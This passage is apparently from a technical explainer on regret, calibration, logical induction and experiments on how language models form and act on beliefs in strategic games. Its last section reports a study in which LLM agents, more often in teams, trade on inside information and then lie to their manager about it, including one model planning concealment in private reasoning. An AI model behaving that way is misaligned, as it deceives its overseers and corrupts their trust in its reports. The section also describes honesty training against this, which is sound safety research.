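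max over f of Σₜ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Here f can be any rule that replaces one action with another, such as "Middle whenever I played Right, and otherwise what I played". For either kind of regret, "no regret" usually means that the learner's average regret per round approaches zero whatever the opponent does.

The calibrated buyer who kept losing on large items has an external regret of 5.3 over ten encounters, because it would have broken even by always declining. A buyer with low external regret could not keep losing like this.

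Deterministic learners fail here too. A rival can make the chosen action earn 0 and every other action earn 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. Randomising solves this problem too. The exponential weights method gives each action a weight that grows with the payoff the action would have earned, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Hartline shows that with k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and n rounds, the method's average external regret is at most 2√(ln k / n). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.02.

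Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn such a method into one with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the method for each action, to limit the regret from not replacing that action with another. If every player's swap regret vanishes, the frequencies of play again approach correlated equilibrium. Low external regret leads only to a looser version, in which no player expects to gain by committing to one fixed action instead of always following the mediator.

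### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can earn if it knows its opponent is a no-regret learner. They compare this amount with the Stackelberg value, the most the player could earn by publicly committing to an action, or a random mixture of actions, and letting the opponent choose its best reply.

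"Strategizing against No-Regret Learners" proves that, under mild conditions, a player facing a no-regret learner can always earn almost as much as it would by committing to a mixture of actions in advance and having the learner best respond. The player can keep playing the same mixture until the learner adapts. In the game of chicken, a no-regret learner comes to yield to a driver who dares in every round. The driver then gets 7 per round and the learner gets 2. The learner has no regret, since daring as well would have earned it 0, so low regret does not protect it from exploitation by an opponent who keeps daring.

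Against many learners, the player can do even better. In the following game, adapted slightly from the one Deng and colleagues use, Row knows that Column is a learner:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row's Stackelberg value is 0. Row can win 2 only by playing Bottom against Right, but if Row plays Bottom more than half the time, Column's best reply is Middle. If Row plays Bottom half the time or less, Row averages at most 0 against Right.

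Suppose that Column always takes the action that would have earned the most so far. Over 1,000 rounds, Row can exploit it as follows:

1. Row plays Top for 500 rounds. Column settles on Left, which builds up a total of 50. Right stays at 0, and Middle falls to −500.
2. Row switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so after about 50 rounds its total has dropped to 0, and Column moves to Right.
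3. Middle would now earn Column 1 per round, but its total is still about −450. It takes the rest of the game to climb back to 0, and Column plays Right until then.
4. Row wins 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in all.

Column finishes with 0. Playing Middle or Right in every round would also have earned 0, and playing Left would have earned −450, so Column's external regret is zero. But Column would have earned 450 more if it had played Middle each time it played Right. Column recorded Row's moves accurately and Row told it nothing false, but Row won because Column gave old evidence as much weight as new.

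Column's rule here is deterministic, so other opponents could leave it with high regret. But Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works against every "mean-based" learner, which is one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff is far below the best action's. Exponential weights and several other standard methods are mean-based. As the 0.1 in the table shrinks, Row's average gain approaches 1 per round.

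### Why low swap regret caps the gain

Deng and colleagues also prove that nobody can earn much more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Suppose the learner has no swap regret. In the rounds where it played Right, Right must have been a best reply to the mixture of Top and Bottom that Row played in those rounds. Row could therefore have earned the same average payoff by committing to that mixture at the start, so that average cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the learner's other actions, so Row's average payoff over the whole game cannot exceed the Stackelberg value either.

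In the example, the copy of the method responsible for Right would start with a fresh record after the switch. That record would soon show Middle earning 1 more per round, and the copy would move Column there. Row would then lose 2 per round. In zero-sum games, and in games where the learner has only two actions, low external regret is enough to guarantee the same cap.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that a learner needs low swap regret to prevent opponents from earning much more than the Stackelberg value in every game. If an opponent can force a total swap regret of R on a learner, there is some game in which an opponent can earn R/2 more than that value. The game may need a huge number of actions, so such a learner may still be hard to exploit in practice.

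The cap can also take many rounds to take effect. In a game that Hartline describes, Row gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. When Row plays Up, the learner gains a small amount, say 0.01, by playing Right instead of Left. A learner with an average regret of 0.005 can still play Left in every round while Row plays Up in half of them, so Row earns 0.5 per round although its Stackelberg value is 0. The learner loses very little, so this matters mainly to a designer who wants to make manipulation unprofitable.

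A more serious limit is that the cap applies only to games in which everyone knows the payoffs. Most deception takes place in games with private information or several stages, and Hartline notes that these games need stronger conditions than low swap regret.

### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book rule so that a reasoner that cannot prove every logical truth in time can still follow it. The paper treats the reasoner's probability for a claim as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. Each day the reasoner publishes its prices, a separate process such as a theorem prover adds newly proved facts, and traders buy or sell.

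A trader is a program that decides what to trade on day n in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. A reasoner that no trader exploits meets the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

The criterion therefore allows a single sure loss but not an endless series of them. Suppose the reasoner gives probability 0.2 to "the nth digit of π is 7" for every large n, and one digit in ten is a 7. Each day, a trader can sell the reasoner a few tickets that pay 1 if a given digit is 7. At a price of 0.2, the trader gains 0.1 per ticket on average and can continue indefinitely. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to move its probability towards 0.1 for digits that are too hard to compute in time.

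*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that for any process that supplies the proofs, there is a computable method of meeting the criterion. The method works because the reasoner can find, for any one trader, prices at which that trader will not trade. As the days pass, the reasoner combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader will not trade.

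The construction has to handle claims about the prices themselves, such as "today's price for this claim is below 0.5". The ticket for this claim is worth 1 if its price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above would leave no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to vary continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must trade nothing at some price in between. It is as if traders could read prices only approximately. Like the reflective oracle's random answers, this blurs the exact threshold that the paradox depends on.

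Through the same device, an inductor learns to answer questions about its own beliefs, such as "is your probability for this claim between 0.4 and 0.6?", and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Its introspection is approximate and learned through experience, whereas the logic of belief assumes perfect introspection from the start.

### Inductors in games, and in finite time

Suppose two inductors play matching pennies every day and each sees the results. "My opponent will show heads on day n" is a claim about a program's output, so each can put a price on it. If one kept overpricing heads on days that a quick program could pick out in advance, a trader could profit without limit, so an inductor cannot keep making this error. If both also choose best replies to their prices, the argument about calibrated players suggests that their play should approach a correlated equilibrium.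 Neither has to give positive probability to the other's exact program or share an oracle with it.

But the criterion applies only to beliefs, not to choices. An inductor can therefore repeat the mistake of the Bayesian players who never experimented, and keep avoiding a good action because of a false belief that it never tests.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, bases its rule on choices instead. Each hypothesis is a fast program that recommends an action and predicts a payoff. Roughly, the agent has to keep testing every hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations yield at least the predicted payoff, so it cannot reject an action forever without trying it. The paper uses the theory to justify Nash equilibrium play. As with Thompson sampling, the tests will sometimes lead the agent to trust a rival it has good reason to doubt.

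Both theories describe the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that logical induction provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The known construction is also far too slow to use, since it eventually has to simulate every trader. The criterion allows any finite loss, however large, so one big fraud by a seller who then leaves does not violate it. It also allows endless losses to a rival with more computing power than a polynomial-time trader.

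### Agreement without a common prior

Calibration can also replace the common prior in the agreement theorem. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor and a predictive model with different information about each day's patient. The two take turns stating a probability for some outcome until their probabilities differ by at most ε, and the outcome is then revealed.

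Ordinary calibration is not enough for this, because it only requires a speaker's forecasts to be right on average. Collina and colleagues require conversation calibration, which means the forecasts are right on average for each combination of the speaker's own forecast and the one the other speaker has just stated. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes this condition as cross-calibration applied to every round of a conversation. In the follow-up *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), a version of low swap regret implies conversation calibration.

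If both parties meet the condition over enough days, then on all but a fraction δ of the days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The proof follows their squared error:

1. Take the days on which one party says v′ and the other replies v. Conversation calibration means that the outcome happened on a fraction v of those days.
2. The reply v therefore has a lower average squared error than v′, by (v − v′)². If they still disagree, this is more than ε².
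3. If at least a fraction δ of all days still have a disagreement in that round, the average error over all days falls by at least δε².
4. The average error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, more than a doctor is likely to have time for. If the parties state only which action they would recommend, and stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best, the limit falls to about 1/(εδ), or 100.

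A Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation-calibrated whoever it talks to, so the result covers the older theorems about Bayesians who share such a prior. But the parties need no prior, and Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into a program that stays conversation-calibrated against any partner.

### When one party wants to mislead

Quick agreement is guaranteed only if both parties are calibrated. Suppose a buyer follows the rule but the seller claims to be certain that every item is good. The buyer learns to answer 0.3, and the two never agree. The buyer's answer is still more accurate than the seller's claim, so the buyer has some protection from a crude liar.

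The protection is incomplete because the rule does not compare the buyer's answer with the buyer's earlier forecasts. If the buyer has heard from the mechanic and first forecasts 0.66 or 0.05, but switches to 0.3 every time the seller claims certainty, it loses the mechanic's information and is still conversation-calibrated. A well-designed program would keep that information, but the theorem guarantees that talking improves on both parties' first forecasts only if the seller is calibrated too.

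Two calibrated parties can reach an agreement that benefits only one of them. If the seller follows the reporting rule that benefits it most, a buyer with no information of its own can repeat the seller's numbers. They agree at once, and the buyer's average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15, but the buyer only breaks even. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol assumes good faith, as do similar debates between language models.

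*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) relies on rivalry between advisers who have their own motives. Suppose one adviser gets the buyer's payoff plus 0.5 whenever the buyer buys, and another gets the buyer's payoff minus 0.5 whenever it buys. Neither shares the buyer's interests, but their payoffs average to exactly the buyer's. Suppose also that either adviser could lead the buyer to its best decision by talking frankly. In equilibrium, neither adviser gains by switching to frank advice, so each already gets at least the payoff that frank advice would bring it. Averaging the two advisers' payoffs shows that the buyer also does at least as well as it would with a frank adviser.

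The general result requires some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs to match the buyer's. Two sellers who both gain from every sale do not meet this condition because they are biased in the same direction, so averaging their payoffs cannot cancel the bias.

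## Whether language models keep these rules when they compete

A designer who wants an agent to be calibrated, or to have low regret, can choose an algorithm with a proof behind it. Language models come with no such proof. Developers train them to continue text and then to give useful answers, and whether the result keeps any rule on belief is a matter for experiment. The experiments ask three different questions:

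- Accuracy: do the model's beliefs fit the evidence it has seen?
- Updating: when more evidence arrives, do its beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires?
- Action: does it choose the action that is best given its beliefs?

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a buyer in the trading game might update correctly from an absurd starting belief, or reach the right probability of 0.68 and still decline to buy the item.

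### Reading a model's beliefs

Asking a model is the easiest way to learn its beliefs, but the beliefs it states may differ from whatever guides its choices. Similarly, people in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games often failed to act on the beliefs they had stated.

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using games in which they know the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, and then try the probe on new games. If the probe also recovers the card in the new games, the hidden state contained information about it.

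Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use both methods in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* and call what the probe recovers an "internal belief". The term can mislead, because a probe shows that information was available when the model chose its action, but not that the model used it. They treat whether the model used it as a separate question. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test is stricter, because an agent passes only if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true.

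### What the models could infer

Sobotka and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, where the last number gives the model's size in billions of parameters. Anyone can download these models and read their hidden states. They played three games:

- Repeated matrix games. Each side has two actions, and the model sees the payoffs and all past moves. Its opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
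- A larger version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins.
- The Chameleon, a party game. Four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or by guessing the word.

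The prompts told the models to reply with their move and nothing else, so they could not write out any reasoning first. In four of the five things they had to infer, the probe was more accurate than the model's own statement:

| Game | What the model had to infer | More accurate reading |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | The opponent's probability of playing A | Internal |
| Matrix games | The equilibrium of a zero-sum game | Internal |
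| Kuhn poker | An opponent's card | Internal |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Internal |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated |

Stated beliefs were sometimes hardly better than always naming the most common answer. The last row is probably an exception because the researchers used a cruder comparison there. They could not train an ordinary probe on the secret words, which have no natural order and change from game to game.

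A probe might also do the inference itself rather than read the result from the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear formula directly on the payoffs and moves listed in the prompt. The formula did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling which of two types the opponent was, so the model must have done some of the inference in those cases. The formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's probability of playing A, as expected, since a count of past moves gives a good estimate.

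Accuracy fell when the models had to combine several inferences. In one test, the prompt described two types of opponent and the model had to work out which it faced. When the types differed only in how often they played A, the probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" ones, accuracy dropped below 65%. It stayed there or fell further when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to derive each type's equilibrium strategy before comparing it with the record. A more flexible, non-linear probe showed the same decline.

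### Whether beliefs move as Bayes' rule requires

Sobotka and colleagues test updating with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, from earlier work by Imran and colleagues. The coefficient compares how far a belief moved with how far it should have moved.

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be of type 1, which plays A with probability 0.8, or type 2, which plays A with probability 0.3. After seeing A, the probability of type 1 should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. The same A would move a starting belief of 0.9 only to 0.96, so changes in probability are awkward to compare. The logarithm of the odds is easier to work with, because a given observation always changes it by the same amount:

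Λ = ln(P(move | type 1) / P(move | type 2)).

For an A, this is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. The model's actual change is

Δ = ln(b′(1) / b′(2)) − ln(b(1) / b(2)),

where b and b′ are its beliefs before and after the move. The coefficient for a given round is the correlation between Δ and Λ over many games. It equals 1 if the two always rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

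A high coefficient does not mean that the beliefs are right. It ignores where they started, and it also ignores the size of the updates. Suppose a sluggish model always moves 40% as far as it should:

| Opponent plays | Correct belief in type 1 | Correct change in log-odds | Sluggish model's belief | Its change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | +0.98 | 0.60 | +0.39 |
| B | 0.22 | −1.25 | 0.38 | −0.50 |

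This model's coefficient is 1, so the paper also reports the slope of the line that best predicts Δ from Λ. The slope would be 0.4 for this model and 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones, but both then followed it less closely. For internal beliefs, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. In the matrix games, Llama's slope started near 1 and then dropped, so its beliefs still moved in the right direction on the whole, but by less than Bayes' rule requires.

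The matrix games give the clearest evidence of this because the prompt states how each type plays. In poker, the researchers calculated the correct update by querying the opponent's model for the probability of its move with each possible card. The player whose beliefs were scored never saw those probabilities, nor did it see the probabilities of the clues in The Chameleon. A low score in either game may therefore mean that the player had inaccurate expectations of its opponent's behavior, even if it updated sensibly on them.

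In the matrix games, late mistakes probably make little difference. After eight As and two Bs, the odds in favour of type 1 are about 209 to 1, and one more A only raises its probability from 0.995 to 0.998. These opponents also never change their strategy. A rival that plays like type 1 for ten rounds and then switches would gain much more from a model that updates too slowly. After the switch, a Bayesian who knew only the two types would favour type 2 after five Bs in a row, while a model whose updates had shrunk to 40% of the right size would need eleven.

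Sobotka and colleagues suggest another way to exploit the models. In round 15, a probe learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden state much faster than the moves in between. They infer that a rival could cooperate at first, cheat in the middle and cooperate again near the end without much penalty. The evidence is indirect, since a move that is hard to read from the hidden state may still affect the model's choice.

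Another poker experiment suggests that Llama 3.1 70B gives too little weight to its opponents' actions. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 stated beliefs about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared each with two correct answers, one based only on the cards the model could see and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first. In the earlier example of an opponent who bets every winning hand and a third of the losing ones, the first answer would leave the probability of a winning hand at 1/2 after a bet, while the second would raise it to 3/4. A player who always kept the probability at 1/2 would expect to gain 1 by calling, even against an opponent who never bluffs, when each call would lose 1.

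However, the effect that Ilanyan and Jain measured is small. The beliefs were closer to the cards-only answer by just 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The model may have given the actions some weight but not enough, or the two correct answers may often have been very similar.

Researchers can also score a model's play without measuring its beliefs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, score models by λ, a measure of how reliably a player picks the better action. In the standard version of quantal response equilibrium, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). The player chooses at random when λ = 0 and almost always chooses the best action when λ is large. Pechon-Elkins and Chun place people's λ between 1 and 2.5, which means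 a person would choose an action worth 1 more than the alternative between 73% and 92% of the time. Researchers cannot tell from a low λ alone whether a player has poor beliefs or fails to act on good ones.

### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues measured what the models lost by not acting on their beliefs. In 1,000 matrix games, they compared each model's expected payoff with what it would have earned by choosing the best reply to its own internal belief. The best reply would have earned more in about 95% of games for all three models.

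This percentage counts small and large gains alike, so the size of the loss is more informative. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best reply to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama's play scored about 34. Best replies to the beliefs read by the probe would have scored about 97. Nearly all the loss therefore occurred after the information was available.

This result is weaker evidence about beliefs than it may seem, because it concerns the opponent's probability of playing A, the one quantity that a simple formula could estimate almost as well from the list of past moves. A sceptic could say that the probe counted the moves and the model never formed a belief. Best replies to the models' stated beliefs also did better than the models' own play, which is stronger evidence because it involves no probe. Those models could say roughly how the opponent played and still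 chose the wrong action.

To test whether internal beliefs affect choices, the researchers changed the beliefs directly, a method called steering. While the model was processing the prompt, they added numbers to its hidden state that changed the probe's reading to a different belief, for example that the opponent held a higher card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to the ones it makes when that belief is true. This happened in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%. The rate was about 50% for gpt-oss in poker, and it was also at chance in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to steer with the same crude method that had failed to read the secret word. These results suggest that the beliefs influence the models' choices only weakly.

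Writing the internal belief into the prompt had a much larger effect on the models' actions, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. A designer who hopes to improve a weak player by giving it good probabilities should therefore check that it can use them.

Part of the trouble was that Llama preferred the letter A. When the best reply was the action called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best reply was B, the probability was lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still preferred the letter A rather than whichever action came first. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the bias. A rival who knew of such a bias could exploit it without deceiving anyone. In matching pennies, for example, a player that shows the side labelled A 70% of the time can lose an average of 0.4 per round when each round is worth 1.

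In one test, the models played well despite having poor beliefs about their opponent, so someone who checked only their beliefs would have expected them to play badly. The probes were least accurate at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced when the prompt described the types only by their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, more often than in the easier versions. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type, and the longer descriptions in the other versions may have distracted them.

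### Models that reason before they answer

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) gives a more favourable picture. It tests eight models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in three games, each played once, in which only the other player's choice is hidden. The first is the guessing game. In the second, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20 again. The researchers made up the third game, a table of payoffs without a story, so that no model could have memorised the answer.

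The researchers first told each model how many steps ahead its opponent reasons, and checked whether it chose the best reply. Most models could do this even for opponents who reason quite deeply, and there was a clear gap between models trained to reason at length and the others. Many of the mistakes in the guessing game were arithmetic errors. The researchers had accepted answers within 5% of the right number, and widening this margin to 10% often improved the scores noticeably.

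When the prompt did not specify how deeply the opponent reasons, o3, R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 most often stopped at level 3. If the target is two thirds of the average, a level-3 player guesses about 15, while a guess of about 22 won the *Politiken* contest. The models also had different expectations of human and artificial opponents. In more complex games, they sometimes stopped reasoning step by step about the opponent and followed simpler rules of their own.

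These results are compatible with those of Sobotka and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model that is told "your opponent reasons two steps ahead" only has to act on that belief. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested first had to work out what to believe from a noisy record or from other players' clues. These models also had to answer immediately, whereas the best models in the other study could reason at length before choosing.

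The second difference seems to matter a great deal. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), which also uses the guessing game, finds a sharp break between the two kinds of model. It reports that strategic reasoning was almost absent until developers released the first reasoning models, although some standard models released later are capable of it too.

In an appendix, Sobotka and colleagues repeat some of their tests on newer commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The first two wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the third did not. The companies do not let outsiders see the hidden states of these models, so the tests use stated beliefs only:

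| Test | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of stated beliefs | About as good as the best downloadable model, or slightly better | Much better in nearly all cases |
| Inferring the opponent's type from separate strategies for blue and red rounds | Worse than with one strategy | Better than with one strategy |
| Bayesian coherence over time | Declines | Declines more slowly |
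| Preference for one letter | Yes, for B | Mostly gone |

Apparently, models that reason can use the extra strategies as additional evidence, while other models lose track of them. Claude stated in its written reasoning how the opponent was likely to play, which may be why Claude's preference for a letter nearly disappeared.

The paper compares payoffs for only one of these models, GPT-5.4 mini. With two actions available, it nearly always acted on its stated belief, and a best reply to that belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games. When the researchers added a third action, that share rose to 28.1%. So a model, at least one that does not reason first, can act consistently on its beliefs in the simplest games but do so less often in slightly harder ones.

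How much to trust each finding therefore depends on which models it covers. The results on internal beliefs, steering and the weak link to action come from 2024 and 2025 models with at most 70 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning. A strong reasoning model of late 2026 may not have the same faults to the same degree. The gradual loss of Bayesian coherence is better supported, since it also appeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wider literature has a similar bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically given a plain model a script, without the added reasoning methods and tools that agents use in practice. Those studies found models surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination.

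### Teams that mislead their manager

The games so far mostly tested whether models could see through others, but *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives them an opportunity to deceive. In a simulation, a model manages a firm's investments. The public advice on a stock is to hold, but the model also receives inside information that a merger is about to be announced. It decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to a manager, who then asks whether it knew about the merger in advance. No prompt tells the model to use the information or to hide anything.

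The researchers compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy and the last makes the trade and writes the report. Some teams passed messages down the line, and others discussed the decision together. Seven downloadable models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families played under four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination. Another language model judged the results:

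| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded on it, hid this in the report and kept hiding it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 88% | 91% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did, mainly because they made twice as many improper trades, as the last row shows. A single agent that had made such a trade was almost as likely as a team to keep lying about it. Deception was most common when the prompt described a threat to the organisation's survival, with teams keeping it up in 87% of all runs under that prompt.

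Onyame and colleagues found shared cover stories in the teams' messages, which suggests that the agents helped one another to deceive. But the team experiments also divide the work, so the agent that writes the report acts on another agent's recommendation. The overall rates cannot show how much of the increase comes from agents encouraging one another and how much from no single agent being responsible for the whole decision.

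In one example, Llama 3.1 70B writes in its private reasoning that it traded on inside information and needs to conceal this. It then tells the manager that its algorithms had spotted market trends. This closely fits Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, since the model tries to make the manager believe something that, by its own account, it does not believe. Written reasoning does not always reliably show what drives a model's behaviour, but here the reply to the manager matches the plan.

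The researchers also tried to train the deception away. They first trained the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie, with nothing about insider trading. Improper trades by teams fell from 68% to 37% of runs, and deception that survived questioning fell from 62% to 30%. They then added a second stage, which they call PACT:

1. A small model that has had the honesty training serves as the teacher, and its parameters no longer change.
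2. A student model, usually a larger one from the same family, writes its own answers to further prompts about honesty.
3. At each word or part of a word, the training compares the student's probabilities for what comes next with the teacher's. It uses D, the measure of prediction error from the grain-of-truth bound, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

The student learns from its own answers, so the teacher corrects it in the situations it gets into. PACT reduced lasting deception from 80% of runs to 3% for teams that had ethical instructions and whose organisation was under threat.

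A manager could also protect itself by allowing for motive, as a sceptical buyer does. Suppose it thinks a well-timed trade is equally likely to be innocent or improper. An innocent team would always deny having inside information, and by the figures above, a guilty team does so 91% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a denial then lowers the probability of an improper trade only from 0.5 to 0.48. After the general honesty training, far fewer teams trade improperly, but about 81% of those that do still keep up the lie, so a denial lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.45. The manager would learn more by checking which messages the agents had received before they traded.
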